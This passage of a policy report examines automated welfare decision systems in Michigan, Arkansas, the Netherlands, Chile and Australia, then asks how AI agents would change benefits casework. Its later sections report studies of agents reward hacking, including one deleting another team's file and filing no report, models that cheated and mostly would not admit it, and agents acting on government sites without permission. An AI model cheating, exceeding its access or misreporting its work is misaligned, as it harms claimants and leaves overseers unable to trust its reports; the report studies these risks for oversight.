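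### Obstacles to an appeal

MiDAS examined claims going back six years, so many of the people it accused no longer drew benefits or checked their online accounts. Cahoo's benefits ended in June 2013, the questionnaire appeared in her account in May 2014, and the fraud finding followed a year later. She admitted deleting some of the agency's emails. Kristen Mendyk had moved without giving the agency her new address. Several of its letters to her came back undelivered, but it kept taking her tax refunds and wages, $5,983.71 in all. A returned letter is easy to record, and a simple rule could have halted collection until someone reached her.

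People who did get the notices received three documents, two of them with the same title and form number. In these, the agency explained why it thought it had overpaid, but not why it thought the person had lied. It gave the 30-day deadline but didn't mention that people with a good reason could appeal later. FOX 17 (2016) reported that state auditors told the agency in April 2016 to explain its accusations better.

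The data could also be incomplete. According to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, records obtained by the Detroit Free Press suggest that a fault in importing data often led MiDAS to accuse people without all the information it needed. A claimant could not have spotted this without seeing the data. Carr writes that when lawyers asked for evidence of fraud, the agency had none to offer.

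Reaching an official was also hard. Auditors found that the agency left 89% of calls unanswered during two weeks in 2014, according to Bridge Michigan. The agency replied that many were repeat attempts and that the figure for individual callers was 48%. People who reached the collections unit with questions about the fraud finding had to hang up and call customer service, according to a later opinion by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The head of the collections unit had no power to stop collection.

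Even a timely appeal might not stop an agency from collecting money on a wrong decision. In December 2014 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910, according to the state supreme court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). He protested on time, but the state's hearings office sent his case back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015. The agency declared its findings void that September and later returned the money.

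### How many findings were wrong?

The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, then reviewed all those that nobody had appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results, from which the totals here follow:

| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
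| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% (about 34,200) |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% (about 9,900) |
| All | 62,784 | 70% (about 44,100) |

The better-known figure of 93% comes from the first 22,427 cases, of which the agency confirmed only 1,462 as fraud. In most of the reversed cases, the agency concluded that people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. It had therefore often identified a real overpayment but wrongly added a penalty, which was larger than the overpayment itself.

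The 44% figure is a reason for caution about human review, because staff making fraud findings could apply the same decision rules as the software. It does not measure how much staff improved the results, since the cases they handled may have been different to begin with.

### What the courts decided about MiDAS

The federal case Zynda v. Arwood helped the most people. Michigan settled it by agreeing to suspend all collection on the automated findings and to review them. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) also said it would keep delaying collection while a fraud appeal was pending.

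Bauserman sought compensation in the state courts. In April 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the six-month time limit for suing began when the agency first took a person's property. The class action could therefore include only people whose money the agency first took on or after 9 March 2015, according to the State of Michigan (2022).

In July 2022 the same court ruled, by four votes to three, that people can claim damages when the state violates their rights under Michigan's constitution. The exceptions are rights that the constitution assigns another branch to enforce, and violations for which another branch already provides an adequate remedy. Neither exception applied. The ordinary benefits appeal was not an adequate remedy because the plaintiffs were challenging the use of MiDAS to take property without due process, not the benefits decision itself. The case could therefore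 continue, but the court did not rule that MiDAS had violated anyone's rights.

The state settled for $20 million that October. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, and about 3,200 people were to share the money, an average of $6,250 each before any legal fees (Bridge Michigan, 2024). The agency had separately refunded $20.8 million after its own review.

The outcome of Cahoo's federal suit depended heavily on who remained in the case. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, let the claim against agency officials proceed because the right to a hearing before the state takes property was clearly established. The trial judge later refused to certify a class, which left only a few individual plaintiffs. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit ruled for the two remaining officials, who were immune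 from damages unless they had broken clearly established law. The four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal months or years before the state took anything. None had lost benefits they were still receiving, so the court was judging a milder version of MiDAS than the original complaint described. It did not decide whether the notices were constitutional.

### Home-care hours in Arkansas

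In Arkansas, disabled people whose care was cut learned that an algorithm had set their hours only when Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at the non-profit Legal Aid of Arkansas, began investigating. The state's ARChoices programme, part of the public health scheme Medicaid, pays for help at home with tasks such as dressing and bathing. Nurses used to decide how much help each person needed. From 2016, a nurse asked each patient 286 questions, and software sorted patients into groups with a standard number of hours, according to a Guardian article in the AI Incident Database.

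Davis (2018), in *Judge*, used Legal Aid's figures to report that by May 2016 the state had reduced hours for 47% of those assessed and raised them for 43%. The lawsuits also exposed an error that no patient could have found alone. According to The Markup (2020), the vendor had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which lowered the hours of hundreds of people.

A federal judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ruled first, in *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016). Ethel Jacobs had sued under the Constitution's due process clause and the Medicaid Act. The judge ruled for her on her claim about notice and ordered the state to give her full relief on it, but rejected her claim that the state lacked "ascertainable standards", meaning rules clear enough for a claimant to find out how the state makes decisions.

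Other recipients went to the state courts. In November 2017, the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against cutting these recipients' hours in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. It agreed that they would probably win and would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and held that they did not have to use the agency's own appeals first. In May 2018 the trial judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the state from using the algorithm until it had properly adopted a rule authorising it, because the state had not given the public adequate notice, as its Administrative Procedure Act required. He did not rule on whether the algorithm's hours were right. His order applied to every recipient because the legal fault affected them all, while Jacobs's victory over her own notice had helped only her.

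### The SyRI judgment

In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague struck down the Dutch system Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI, "System Risk Indication"), which combined data from many public bodies, such as tax and benefits records, to pick out people worth investigating for fraud. Civil society groups had challenged the law behind the system, and nobody had to prove that it had wrongly flagged them.

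The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. But it held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, because it did not strike a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion. The government kept the risk model and its indicators secret, and had no duty to tell people individually that the system had produced a risk report about them. As a result, neither they nor the judges could check how the model worked. The court declared that the legislation had no binding effect. It saw a risk of discrimination because the government had used SyRI in poor neighbourhoods, but did not find that discrimination had occurred. It also left open whether a SyRI risk report counted as an automated decision under EU data protection law.

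### Why successful appeals changed so little

Judges upheld only 8% of the Michigan fraud findings that people appealed, according to the audit described in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016). They reversed, dismissed or modified the others, or sent them back to the agency. But appeals resolved only 4,955 cases, and the later review reversed about nine times as many findings that nobody had contested.

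An agency can lose repeatedly and treat each ruling as applying only to that case, as Australia's Department of Human Services did with tribunal rulings on Robodebt. Arkansas did something similar. By law, people who appeal a benefit cut in time can keep their benefits until the appeal is decided, but the state often cut their care immediately. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Three disabled Arkansans obtain historic settlement and program improvements* (2023) says the firm told the state about this error at least 18 times between 2016 and 2019. In the three cases that led to a new lawsuit, the state restored care only after litigation or a lawyer's call. De Liban told the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette that "hundreds or thousands" of others appealed without coming to Legal Aid.

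In that lawsuit, the Eighth Circuit (2022), another federal appeals court, held that recipients have a clearly established right to specific notice of a reduction, and refused to grant the officials immunity at that early stage. The state then settled for $460,000 and agreed to rewrite its notices, train staff, and give people longer to appeal with their care in place. These changes covered about 11,000 people. The state also agreed to report regularly to Legal Aid, so that someone outside the agency could see whether the error came back.

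### From one reversal to every similar case

In Michigan, the general review resulted more from outside pressure than from individual appeals. The US Department of Labor warned the agency in September 2015 that an automated system is not allowed to decide that someone committed fraud, and repeated this in a formal report after the agency disagreed. A congressman published the early review figures, and the Zynda settlement required the agency to carry out the review.

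An agency could make this link routine by recording why each reversed decision was wrong. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons for 6,872 reversals in cases that had involved staff. Averaged wages caused the error in 72% of them. In another 7.5%, evidence had reached the agency after its decision and stayed on file. Only 15% depended on new information from the claimant. The agency could find the first two groups by searching its database, if its records show the method and the dates. One successful appeal against averaged wages in 2014 could therefore have led the agency to thousands of similar findings.

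One objection to such reviews is that they are slow and expensive. If each case took an hour, Michigan's 62,784 cases would have occupied about 35 people for a year, and staff can't process new claims while they are reopening old files. Individual checks can also leave honest people waiting. In December 2022, after a wave of real fraud during the pandemic, the agency had made no payments in nearly 80% of about 800,000 open fraud investigations, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. A single ruling may also depend on unusual facts or be wrong.

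Stopping a system can hurt people too. After Griffen's order, Arkansas said it had no approved way to assess new applicants. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that De Liban proposed letting nurses decide again, but that a federal official replied that the government had not approved any alternative method. The state tried to bring the algorithm back with an emergency rule, which Griffen blocked within days. He later held the department in contempt, but the state's Supreme Court overturned the contempt order in 2019.

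Sampling would answer much of the objection about cost. After a reversal that might affect others, an agency could check 50 similar cases chosen at random. If 85% of such decisions were wrong, it would find about 42 errors, and a full review would clearly be justified. If 5% were wrong, it would find two or three and could look for a narrower cause. Meanwhile, it could suspend collection for the whole group at little cost, because it can still collect genuine debts later. Continuing to pay benefits during a review is riskier, since the agency may never recover money it should not have paid, but the people who depend on those payments would be hurt most by a delay.

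A recent case from another Michigan agency would suit such a check. The state's health department denied Marie Noon Medicaid in September 2025 and reversed the decision only in January 2026, after months of appeals, according to NPR's *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people*. Her lawyer, Anastassia Kolosova, believes the software used the wrong income formula because it did not identify Noon as disabled, although the state already had that information. Kolosova's organisation gets two or three calls a month about denials in the same programme, but she has been unable to get a meeting about the cause. The department says it knows of no systemic problem, and Deloitte, which operates the software, says it found no anomalies causing routine denials. The department could test both statements by checking whether its own records showed a disability in 50 recent denials in that programme.

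## Have agencies built the oversight they lacked?

Michigan's health department could check 50 of its own denials without a new law. Most of the rules governments have introduced since the scandals instead concern what an agency must tell the public. Disclosure helps lawyers and journalists question a system, but oversight also requires staff, money and the power to stop the system.

### How Chilean agencies answered

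Chile's transparency council recommended in the Diario Oficial (2024) that agencies list on their websites every automated or semi-automated system that affects people's rights or their access to benefits, explain how each one works, and update the entries at least monthly. The council's definition covers any software that helps an official make a decision, including risk scores. The recommendations are voluntary, but a separate law requires agencies to answer requests for information.

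The council tested both in the review that Chilean media reported in 2026. Its staff posed as an ordinary member of the public on 16 September 2025 and sent requests to 18 central government agencies that appeared to use such systems for benefits or services (Consejo para la Transparencia, *Evaluación Transparencia Algorítmica*, 2026). Later that month, they checked the agencies' websites.

Six of the 18 agencies breached the law on information requests, five by giving incomplete answers and one by replying late. The social security regulator, for example, cited but did not attach a consultant's final report on a model that helps resolve complaints about medical leave. It also withheld the model's manual, and the public health insurer withheld the manual for a similar system. Both said disclosure would hamper their enforcement work.

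Ten public bodies had opened the recommended section on their websites. Only three described a system there, but six of the other seven, including five public works bodies, stated that they had none. It is more worrying that six of the nine agencies that told the council they were using such systems had not opened a section.

Some agencies did not know what systems they had. The agricultural development institute replied that it was still working out whether its systems were automated. When the council asked a hospital about a risk prediction model, the hospital answered that the model was not a decision system. The science undersecretariat had a system but no documents about it, because the ministerial team that developed it had left office in March 2022.

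Ten agencies reported a total of 14 systems, one of them no longer in use. The council requested these documents for each:

| Document | Supplied | Agency said it did not exist | Refused or not supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual or decision criteria | 6 systems | 4 systems | 4 systems |
| Reports on results, progress or audits | 5 systems | 7 systems | 2 systems |

Five of the ten systems had no report of any kind. The other five may not have had an audit, because the council counted progress reports together with audits. The education undersecretariat said it had neither a manual nor a report for the algorithm that assigns children to schools, which it obtained from the University of Chile under a contract worth 121 million pesos.

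Agencies could have demanded more from their suppliers, but were not required to. Since 2022, the government's standard tender terms have let agencies commission an independent audit when an algorithm might disadvantage a protected group. Guidance from 2023 recommends contract clauses that require the supplier to explain the model in terms the buyer understands.

The council asked about documents, contractors and data protection, but not about how many employees checked a system's results, what the agency spent on testing, or who could suspend the system. An agency could therefore have answered every question perfectly without having anyone who could find a wrong score.

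### The child protection instrument was not covered

The review included no child protection agency, but it did include the Undersecretariat for Social Assessment, which developed the instrument for detecting children at risk. It was among the most open of the 18 reviewed. It supplied its criteria and reports, and its website gave a specific route for complaints. But the council asked it only about two systems that classify households by their economic situation, the same two listed on its website. One of them is used in 21 programmes and procedures, including scholarships and school meals.

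If the child protection instrument uses software to rank children, it meets the council's criteria for publication, because it affects which families an office approaches. It was not on the website in September 2025, perhaps because it was not yet running or because officials did not regard it as a decision system. The council could have found out by asking the undersecretariat about every system it used, as it did with the consumer protection service.

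### A data protection law without a regulator

Chile's new data protection law would make some of this disclosure compulsory. *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (24 Horas, 2026) reports that Congress approved a bill in November postponing the law's start from 1 December 2026 to 15 October 2027, partly because the regulator that will enforce it was not yet running. The regulator should have been operating by 1 June, according to *La difícil implementación de la ley de protección de datos personales* (Marusic, 2026). Associations of large companies had cited its absence when calling for a delay.

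Public bodies also gain time to prepare. Under an earlier version of the bill, the postponement was meant to leave their duties unchanged, according to Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026). The final bill provides for early appointment of the regulator's board, according to El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026). El Mostrador's opinion column *Ley de Datos Personales* (2026) argued that the extra ten and a half months make sense if the government uses them to appoint the board, set up the regulator and publish its guidance on time.

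Chile's law (Diario Oficial, 2024) gives people a right to object to decisions based on automated processing if those decisions have legal effects or significantly affect them. The equivalent European right covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, the same restriction that Green found in 20 policies. The Chilean article does not contain that word, so it might also apply to a score that a caseworker uses. The regulator or the courts will have to decide whether it does.

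An exception applies when another law authorises the decision and provides safeguards. The government might rely on it for the child protection instrument, which has had a legal basis since 2022. Even then, people keep the right to an explanation, human intervention and a review of the decision. A family can use these rights only if it knows that a score exists. The law requires organisations to publish the existence of automated decisions, the logic behind them and their expected consequences, but a family that office staff are about to visit may never see a notice on a website.

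Organisations must also carry out an impact assessment before they start any processing likely to put people's rights at high risk. They must always do one for large-scale processing and for automated profiling with significant legal effects. The regulator's guidance must cover the purpose of the processing, whether it is necessary and proportionate, its risks, and how to reduce them. The article does not require anyone to measure how often a prediction is right, and consulting the regulator about a high risk is optional. An agency could therefore write a thorough assessment of how a risk score affects privacy without calculating the score's precision.

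A dispute could take eight months or more to resolve. Under the general procedure, an organisation has 30 days to answer a request and can extend this by another 30. If it refuses, the person can complain to the regulator, which has up to six months to decide. Someone who asks for a correction can also ask the organisation to stop processing the disputed data in the meantime, and it must respond within two working days. That could keep a wrong record out of further decisions, but it would not restore a benefit that the agency had already cut.

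When a Chilean public body breaks the data protection law, the regulator can fine its head between 20% and 50% of a month's salary. If the breach continues, the fine doubles and the head is suspended for five days. If the breach involves sensitive data, the fine is 50% and the suspension can last up to 30 days. The law treats a person's socioeconomic situation as sensitive data, so most breaches involving a benefits system would probably fall under the stricter rule. The risk of a personal fine gives the head of an agency a reason to question a system, but the agency still needs someone who understands the system well enough to answer.

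### What Australia changed

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme wrote that the government "should consider" a consistent legal framework for automated services and a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. Under this wording, the government could consider both ideas without adopting either. In November 2023, the government accepted 56 of the 57 recommendations, some only in principle. A year later, the Attorney-General's Department was still consulting the public on what the framework should contain.

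Parliament's reforms in 2024 were narrower. It passed the tribunal bill Kyrou had described, which brought back the Administrative Review Council. It also amended the Privacy Act. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Act, including government agencies, must state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their software makes or substantially helps to make, and what kinds of personal information it uses. A benefit recipient could learn from such a policy that an agency automates some debt decisions, but not whether software produced their own debt.

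A later failure suggests that existing systems, as well as new proposals, need a legal check. In August 2025, the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on an automated process that had cancelled the income support of 964 jobseekers between April 2022 and July 2024. Parliament had changed the law to require officials to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling a payment, but the software kept cancelling payments without that step. Services Australia, the successor to the department that ran Robodebt, operated the process with the employment department.

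The cancellations continued for a year after the royal commission published its report. The commission's recommendations on the budget process apply only to new proposals, so they would not have prevented the cancellations, which came from an automated process that was already running when the law changed. To catch such a problem, an agency needs a list of the legal provisions each automated process depends on, and a lawyer who checks the list whenever Parliament amends one of those provisions.

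### Registers and audits in the Netherlands

The Dutch government opened its national algorithm register in December 2022. Agencies write their own entries, which limits how far readers can rely on them, as Amsterdam's outdated entry for Smart Check shows.

The register is also far from complete. In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit asked central government organisations about their use of AI and counted 433 systems, some of them still experiments. Only about 5% were in the register. The auditors found that the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they used.

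Audits can uncover problems that an agency does not know about or would not publish. In 2022 the same court examined nine government algorithms in detail, and only three met all of its basic requirements. The other six had weaknesses such as poor control over the algorithm's performance, a risk of bias, or inadequate protection against unauthorised access. The Chilean council relied on the agencies' answers and published information, so it could not have found most faults like these.

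But an audit of nine algorithms leaves hundreds unexamined, and its results go out of date when an agency retrains a model or changes a rule. Auditors can check whether an agency monitors its own systems, but they cannot do that monitoring for it every month.

### What the AI Act will require of benefits agencies

The European Union's AI Act puts more duties on agencies that use AI. Its strictest rules apply to systems it classifies as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

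The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them. They will now apply to benefits systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts, from 2 August 2028. Systems already in use may have longer, because the original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply.

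Under the Act, a deploying agency must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This is more specific than the Chilean law's right to human intervention, and it covers several of the conditions caseworkers in Allegheny and Colorado needed. The agency must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. If the agency has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities. Few of the other rules deal with stopping a whole system.

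A public body must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses such a system. It has to describe:

- how, how often and for how long it will use the system
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and how it could harm them
- how staff will oversee the system
- what the agency will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The agency must then notify the national supervisory authority of the results. Amsterdam had examined many of the same issues before its pilot, but it learned only from the pilot that Smart Check would flag too many people.

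The Act has two gaps that matter for the cases in this report. Its definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so it would probably exclude Robodebt and MiDAS, which harmed more people than any of the risk scores described here. Its list of high-risk uses also omits child protection. A score that decides which families receive a service might count as a test of eligibility, but a score that helps a hotline choose whom to investigate fits that description less well.

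### Who would do the work

The rules differ much more in what they require for staffing and stopping a system than in what they require for disclosure:

| Rule | What an agency discloses | Who checks the system | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile's transparency recommendations | Purpose, workings, data and complaint route | Not specified | Not specified |
| Chile's data protection law | Automated decisions, their logic and consequences | Not specified; a data protection officer is optional | The regulator can suspend the use of a complainant's data |
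| Australia's privacy amendment | Kinds of decisions and data | Not specified | Not specified |
| EU AI Act | Use of the system, to the people affected | Trained staff with authority and support | The deploying agency, which must suspend a dangerous system |

Even where a rule calls for staff, it may not fund them. Chile's digital government secretariat, SGD, tells public bodies to start preparing for the data protection law by choosing an existing official to coordinate the work, and at this stage it prioritizes management skills over independence. A public body may also appoint a data protection officer, who must meet the law's standards of expertise and independence. But the post has to come out of the body's current staff allocation, so someone must be taken away from other work.

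The ministry behind Alerta Niñez shows what a motivated agency can do in these conditions. In *Los desafíos para instituciones públicas*, Achá Álvarez describes how the ministry's social information division, which she heads, began organising its data in 2018, years before the new law. At first, her staff sometimes found it difficult or impossible to find out what data the ministry held about a person and who it had shared them with. They looked for free courses, wrote their own assessment forms and examined the privacy risks of about two dozen projects, and the ministry made changes as a result.

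Achá Álvarez expects public bodies that have not started this work to face an enormous challenge, because an agency can't create good data management by issuing an order. She is an official describing her own division, but her account is believable partly because she admits what the ministry could not do. However, her account is about privacy, and testing a risk score takes different skills, which the maintenance contracts for Alerta Niñez did not cover.

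Australia's royal commission made 57 recommendations, but it didn't specifically recommend that Services Australia hire people who can test its software either. It called for more social workers, regular training for government lawyers and proper resources for the office that coordinates legal services. It also suggested that the agency might set up an internal college and have senior managers spend time in frontline offices. The proposed monitoring body would need people who can test software, but they would work outside the agency and could not examine every change to its systems.

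Governments that want technical staff have trouble finding them. Britain's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that about half of the digital and data posts advertised in civil service recruitment campaigns had gone unfilled the previous year. That month, the United States government closed 18F, an in-house team of technologists that had helped federal and state agencies buy and build software. California had used 18F's advice when replacing its child welfare case management system. An agency without such advice depends more on what its supplier tells it, as Salta's ministry did.

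Some useful checks need few people. If each review takes an hour, reviewing 50 randomly chosen decisions a month would take about a third of one full-time employee's time. The agency would also need a statistician for a few days to design the sample, and a manager who would act on the results. The AI Act requires agencies to monitor high-risk systems, but it sets no minimum for the number of decisions checked or staff assigned.

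## What changes when the system acts instead of advising?

Reviewing 50 decisions a month works well when each case contains one decision that matters, as when an official acts on a risk score. An AI agent makes a series of smaller decisions, and it may have already sent a letter and stopped a payment by the time an official looks at the case.

Welfare agencies have already used software that acts on cases. Robodebt raised debts and MiDAS recorded findings of fraud, mostly without staff involvement. Both followed fixed rules, so a flaw found in one case was present in thousands of others. But an AI agent may handle two similar cases differently, so an error in one reveals less about the other.

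### One overpayment case, handled twice

A hypothetical claimant on unemployment benefit earns $420 at a café in March and reports it. The café pays her late, on 9 April, so the tax record shows $420 in April, a month for which she reported no income. Under the benefit's rules, income counts in the month a person earns it, so she owes nothing.

Suppose first that the agency uses a risk score. The mismatch puts her claim near the top of the list, and an official opens the file. The official decides the mismatch needs explaining, requests her bank records and writes to ask about the April payment. She replies, "That's the café money. I already told you about it." The official looks for an earlier report, finds the one from March and closes the case.

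An AI agent starts from the same mismatch but treats the April payment as new income. It requests her bank records, which show $420 arriving on 9 April. It writes to ask her whether she received $420 from the café that month. She gives the same reply. The agent records this as confirmation, finds no income report for April and suspends her benefit.

A tired official could misread the reply too. The difference is in how many chances a person has to notice the mistake:

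| Step | With a risk score | With an AI agent | What happened to the human decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the case | Software ranks claims, and a manager has set the cut-off | The same | Unchanged |
| Reading the file | An official decides whether the mismatch needs explaining | The agent decides | Disappeared |
| Requesting bank records | An official decides whether the intrusion is justified | The agent uses access it already has | Moved to the manager who granted the access |
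| Writing to the claimant | An official chooses the question and the deadline | The agent chooses within its instructions | Moved in part to whoever wrote the instructions |
| Interpreting the reply | An official decides what she means | The agent decides | Disappeared |
| Suspending payment | An official decides | The agent suspends it | Moved to after the event, if she complains or someone checks |

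A manager who gives an agent standing access to bank records decides in advance that it may look at any claimant's account, without seeing any of their files. That may be more consistent than leaving the decision to individual officials, but nobody then asks whether there is a good reason to look at a particular claimant's account.

The agency could have the agent prepare the suspension for an official to approve. The official would then receive a file assembled by the agent, with bank records it chose to request, an answer to a question it wrote, and perhaps a summary. Staff in Allegheny and Colorado could correct a score because they knew the allegation, which the score left out. Here the official would have to find the March report independently, and searching every file for something the agent overlooked takes almost as long as doing the case by hand.

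Agents do have one large advantage, which is that they can make inquiries with little staff time. An agent could ask every employer for the dates of every job, which Robodebt skipped to save staff time. If it did so reliably, it would clear people whom Robodebt wrongly charged, including the woman in this example.

### What agencies run in 2026

The model that Britain's DWP is testing to pick Universal Credit claims for review only advises, because staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK. The department's plans beyond that are vague. In July a member of Parliament asked how many of its staff were in teams considering the impact of AI on the welfare system. The department replied, in an answer UK Parliament published in September, that teams in policy, operations and digital were considering it, but gave no number and named no project. The department wants to be a leader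 in public service innovation and to raise productivity, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP's approach to innovation*, and AI agents that handle whole cases would be an obvious way to pursue those aims.

An October 2025 version of Services Australia's *How we use Artificial Intelligence* gives a more concrete list. It includes digital assistants that take customers' questions, and tools that check whether an uploaded document has missing pages or needs rotating. Other tools turn written forms into text, sort scanned images and send them to the right part of the agency, or pick out themes in customer feedback.

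All of these tools help staff or claimants. None of the British or Australian descriptions mentions an AI agent that can grant, cut or suspend a payment. The child protection tools in Chile, Pennsylvania and Colorado also only produce a score. This is weak evidence about what exists elsewhere, because governments' own lists, such as the Dutch register, leave so much out.

A tool that only assists officials can still affect what someone is paid. If software that sorts scanned documents sends a payslip to the wrong team, the official deciding the claim will not see it. Something similar happened in Michigan, where some claimants' evidence reached the unemployment agency but stayed on file. An agent that drafts letters for an official to send could start sending them itself after a permissions change. That change may look like a minor technical update, but it removes a human decision from every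 case.

### Twenty steps at 98%

The agent in the café case performed only a few visible actions, but each contains smaller steps, such as finding the right employer, reading a date on a bank statement and deciding which month a payment belongs to. Suppose a case takes 20 steps, and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time regardless of how the others went. Suppose also that it never goes back to fix a mistake. The chance of finishing the case without an error is:

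*0.98 × 0.98 × … (20 times) = 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67*

One case in three would contain at least one mistake. For 95% of cases to be error-free, the agent would have to get each step right about 99.74% of the time.

Some mistakes matter more than others, since a wrong suspension does more harm than a clumsy sentence in a letter. The calculation also rests on two strong assumptions, and relaxing either one changes the answer substantially.

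The first is independence, but in practice errors probably cluster in difficult files. Suppose nine files in ten are simple, and the agent gets 99.9% of the steps in them right. In the tenth, it gets only 80.9% right. The average is still 98% per step, but now 88% of all cases finish without an error, compared with only 1.4% of the difficult ones. An agency that looked only at the total would think the system had improved, even though nearly everyone with irregular earnings or a confusing work history had a mistake in their case.

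The other assumption is that nothing gets corrected along the way. Caseworkers make mistakes too, but they often notice that something doesn't fit and go back. If an agent repaired half of its errors, the error rate per step would fall from 2% to 1%, and 82% of cases would finish without an uncorrected error. An early mistake can also make later ones more likely. In the café case, the agent wrote a badly chosen question because it had misread the file.

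### How consistent are the best models?

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models get easy questions right on every attempt. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions in groups of four close variants and put each question to 18 models six times. One question is how many of the coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

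The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their calculated chance of being right on all of 16 tries, four at each of the four variants, averaged 85.8%. That chance was lower for some other leading models. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, was right 91.2% of the time on a single try and had a 63.0% chance of being right on all 16.

These results also show how unrealistic it can be to assume that errors are fully independent. GPT-6.2 Astra, the most consistent model, was right 97.8% of the time on one try. If its errors had been independent, it would have been right on all 16 tries about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). The actual figure was 92.4%, because a model that gets a question right once usually gets it right again, and it fails some questions every time. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six tries. An agency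 could therefore run the same file through an agent several times and get the same wrong answer each time.

Errors on different variants were much closer to independent. Gemini 4 Carbon had an 80.5% chance of being right on all 16 tries, compared with 77.4% if the errors had been fully independent. So an agent that treats one claimant correctly may still make a mistake with another whose circumstances differ only slightly, and a test on a handful of typical cases would not show this.

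Different companies' models also tended to fail on the same questions. In one group of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, though the models rarely failed the other three. Using a second model to check the first would therefore catch fewer errors than their separate error rates would suggest.

Two of the weaknesses that Kelly and colleagues found would matter in a benefits office. Visual perception caused about 73% of the wrong answers, and reading text in images was among the models' worst subjects, so photographs of payslips and handwritten notes are likely to cause errors. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of reading the detail the researchers had changed. A model could make the same kind of error with a claimant whose situation looks like an ordinary case of undeclared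 income except for one fact.

The study does not show that caseworkers would do better. People answered the final test's questions correctly 90.8% of the time, which is below the best models' score on a single try. The selection of questions favoured people, because the researchers kept only those that at least three of four people had solved and at least one model had failed. For the same reason, the models' error rates on ordinary paperwork are probably lower. The models also had to give single answers without tools, whereas an agent working through a case can look things up and check its work, but can also act on a wrong answer before anyone has seen it.

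### Reaching the goal by the wrong route

Besides making accidental errors such as misreading a payslip, agents sometimes complete a task by breaking its rules or defeating its purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. The security company Gray Swan measures this in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. The tracker runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

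The table shows these results beside those of Kelly and colleagues. The figures for the two Claude models and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker.

| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 tries | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 0.8% |
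| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 8.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 92.5% | 68.9% | 18.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1% | 56.8% | 62.8% |

A model can answer consistently and still break the rules. Gemini 4 Neon was far more consistent than Claude Opus 5.5 but cheated about twice as often. An agency that chose a supplier by accuracy alone would miss this. Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% to 62.8% across models, so the choice of model is very important.

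In a benefits office, an agent might cheat by filling in a missing income figure with an estimate so that it can close the case. Robodebt's designers openly built that shortcut into the software. An agent told to clear a backlog could start using it on its own, in some cases only, and leave files that look complete. At Robodebt's peak of 20,000 cases a week, cheating in 0.8% of cases would affect 160 people a week, and cheating in 4.1% would affect 820. Real rates could be higher or lower, because routine benefits work differs from Gray Swan's scenarios.

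Asking the agent what it did is an unreliable check. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. Those tasks are very different from benefits work, but an agency that audited an agent using its case notes would also be relying on the agent's own account of what it did.

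### Agents on government websites

In 2026, agents belonging to two AI companies acted on government systems without permission. Neither incident was a welfare deployment, and no government was using the agents.

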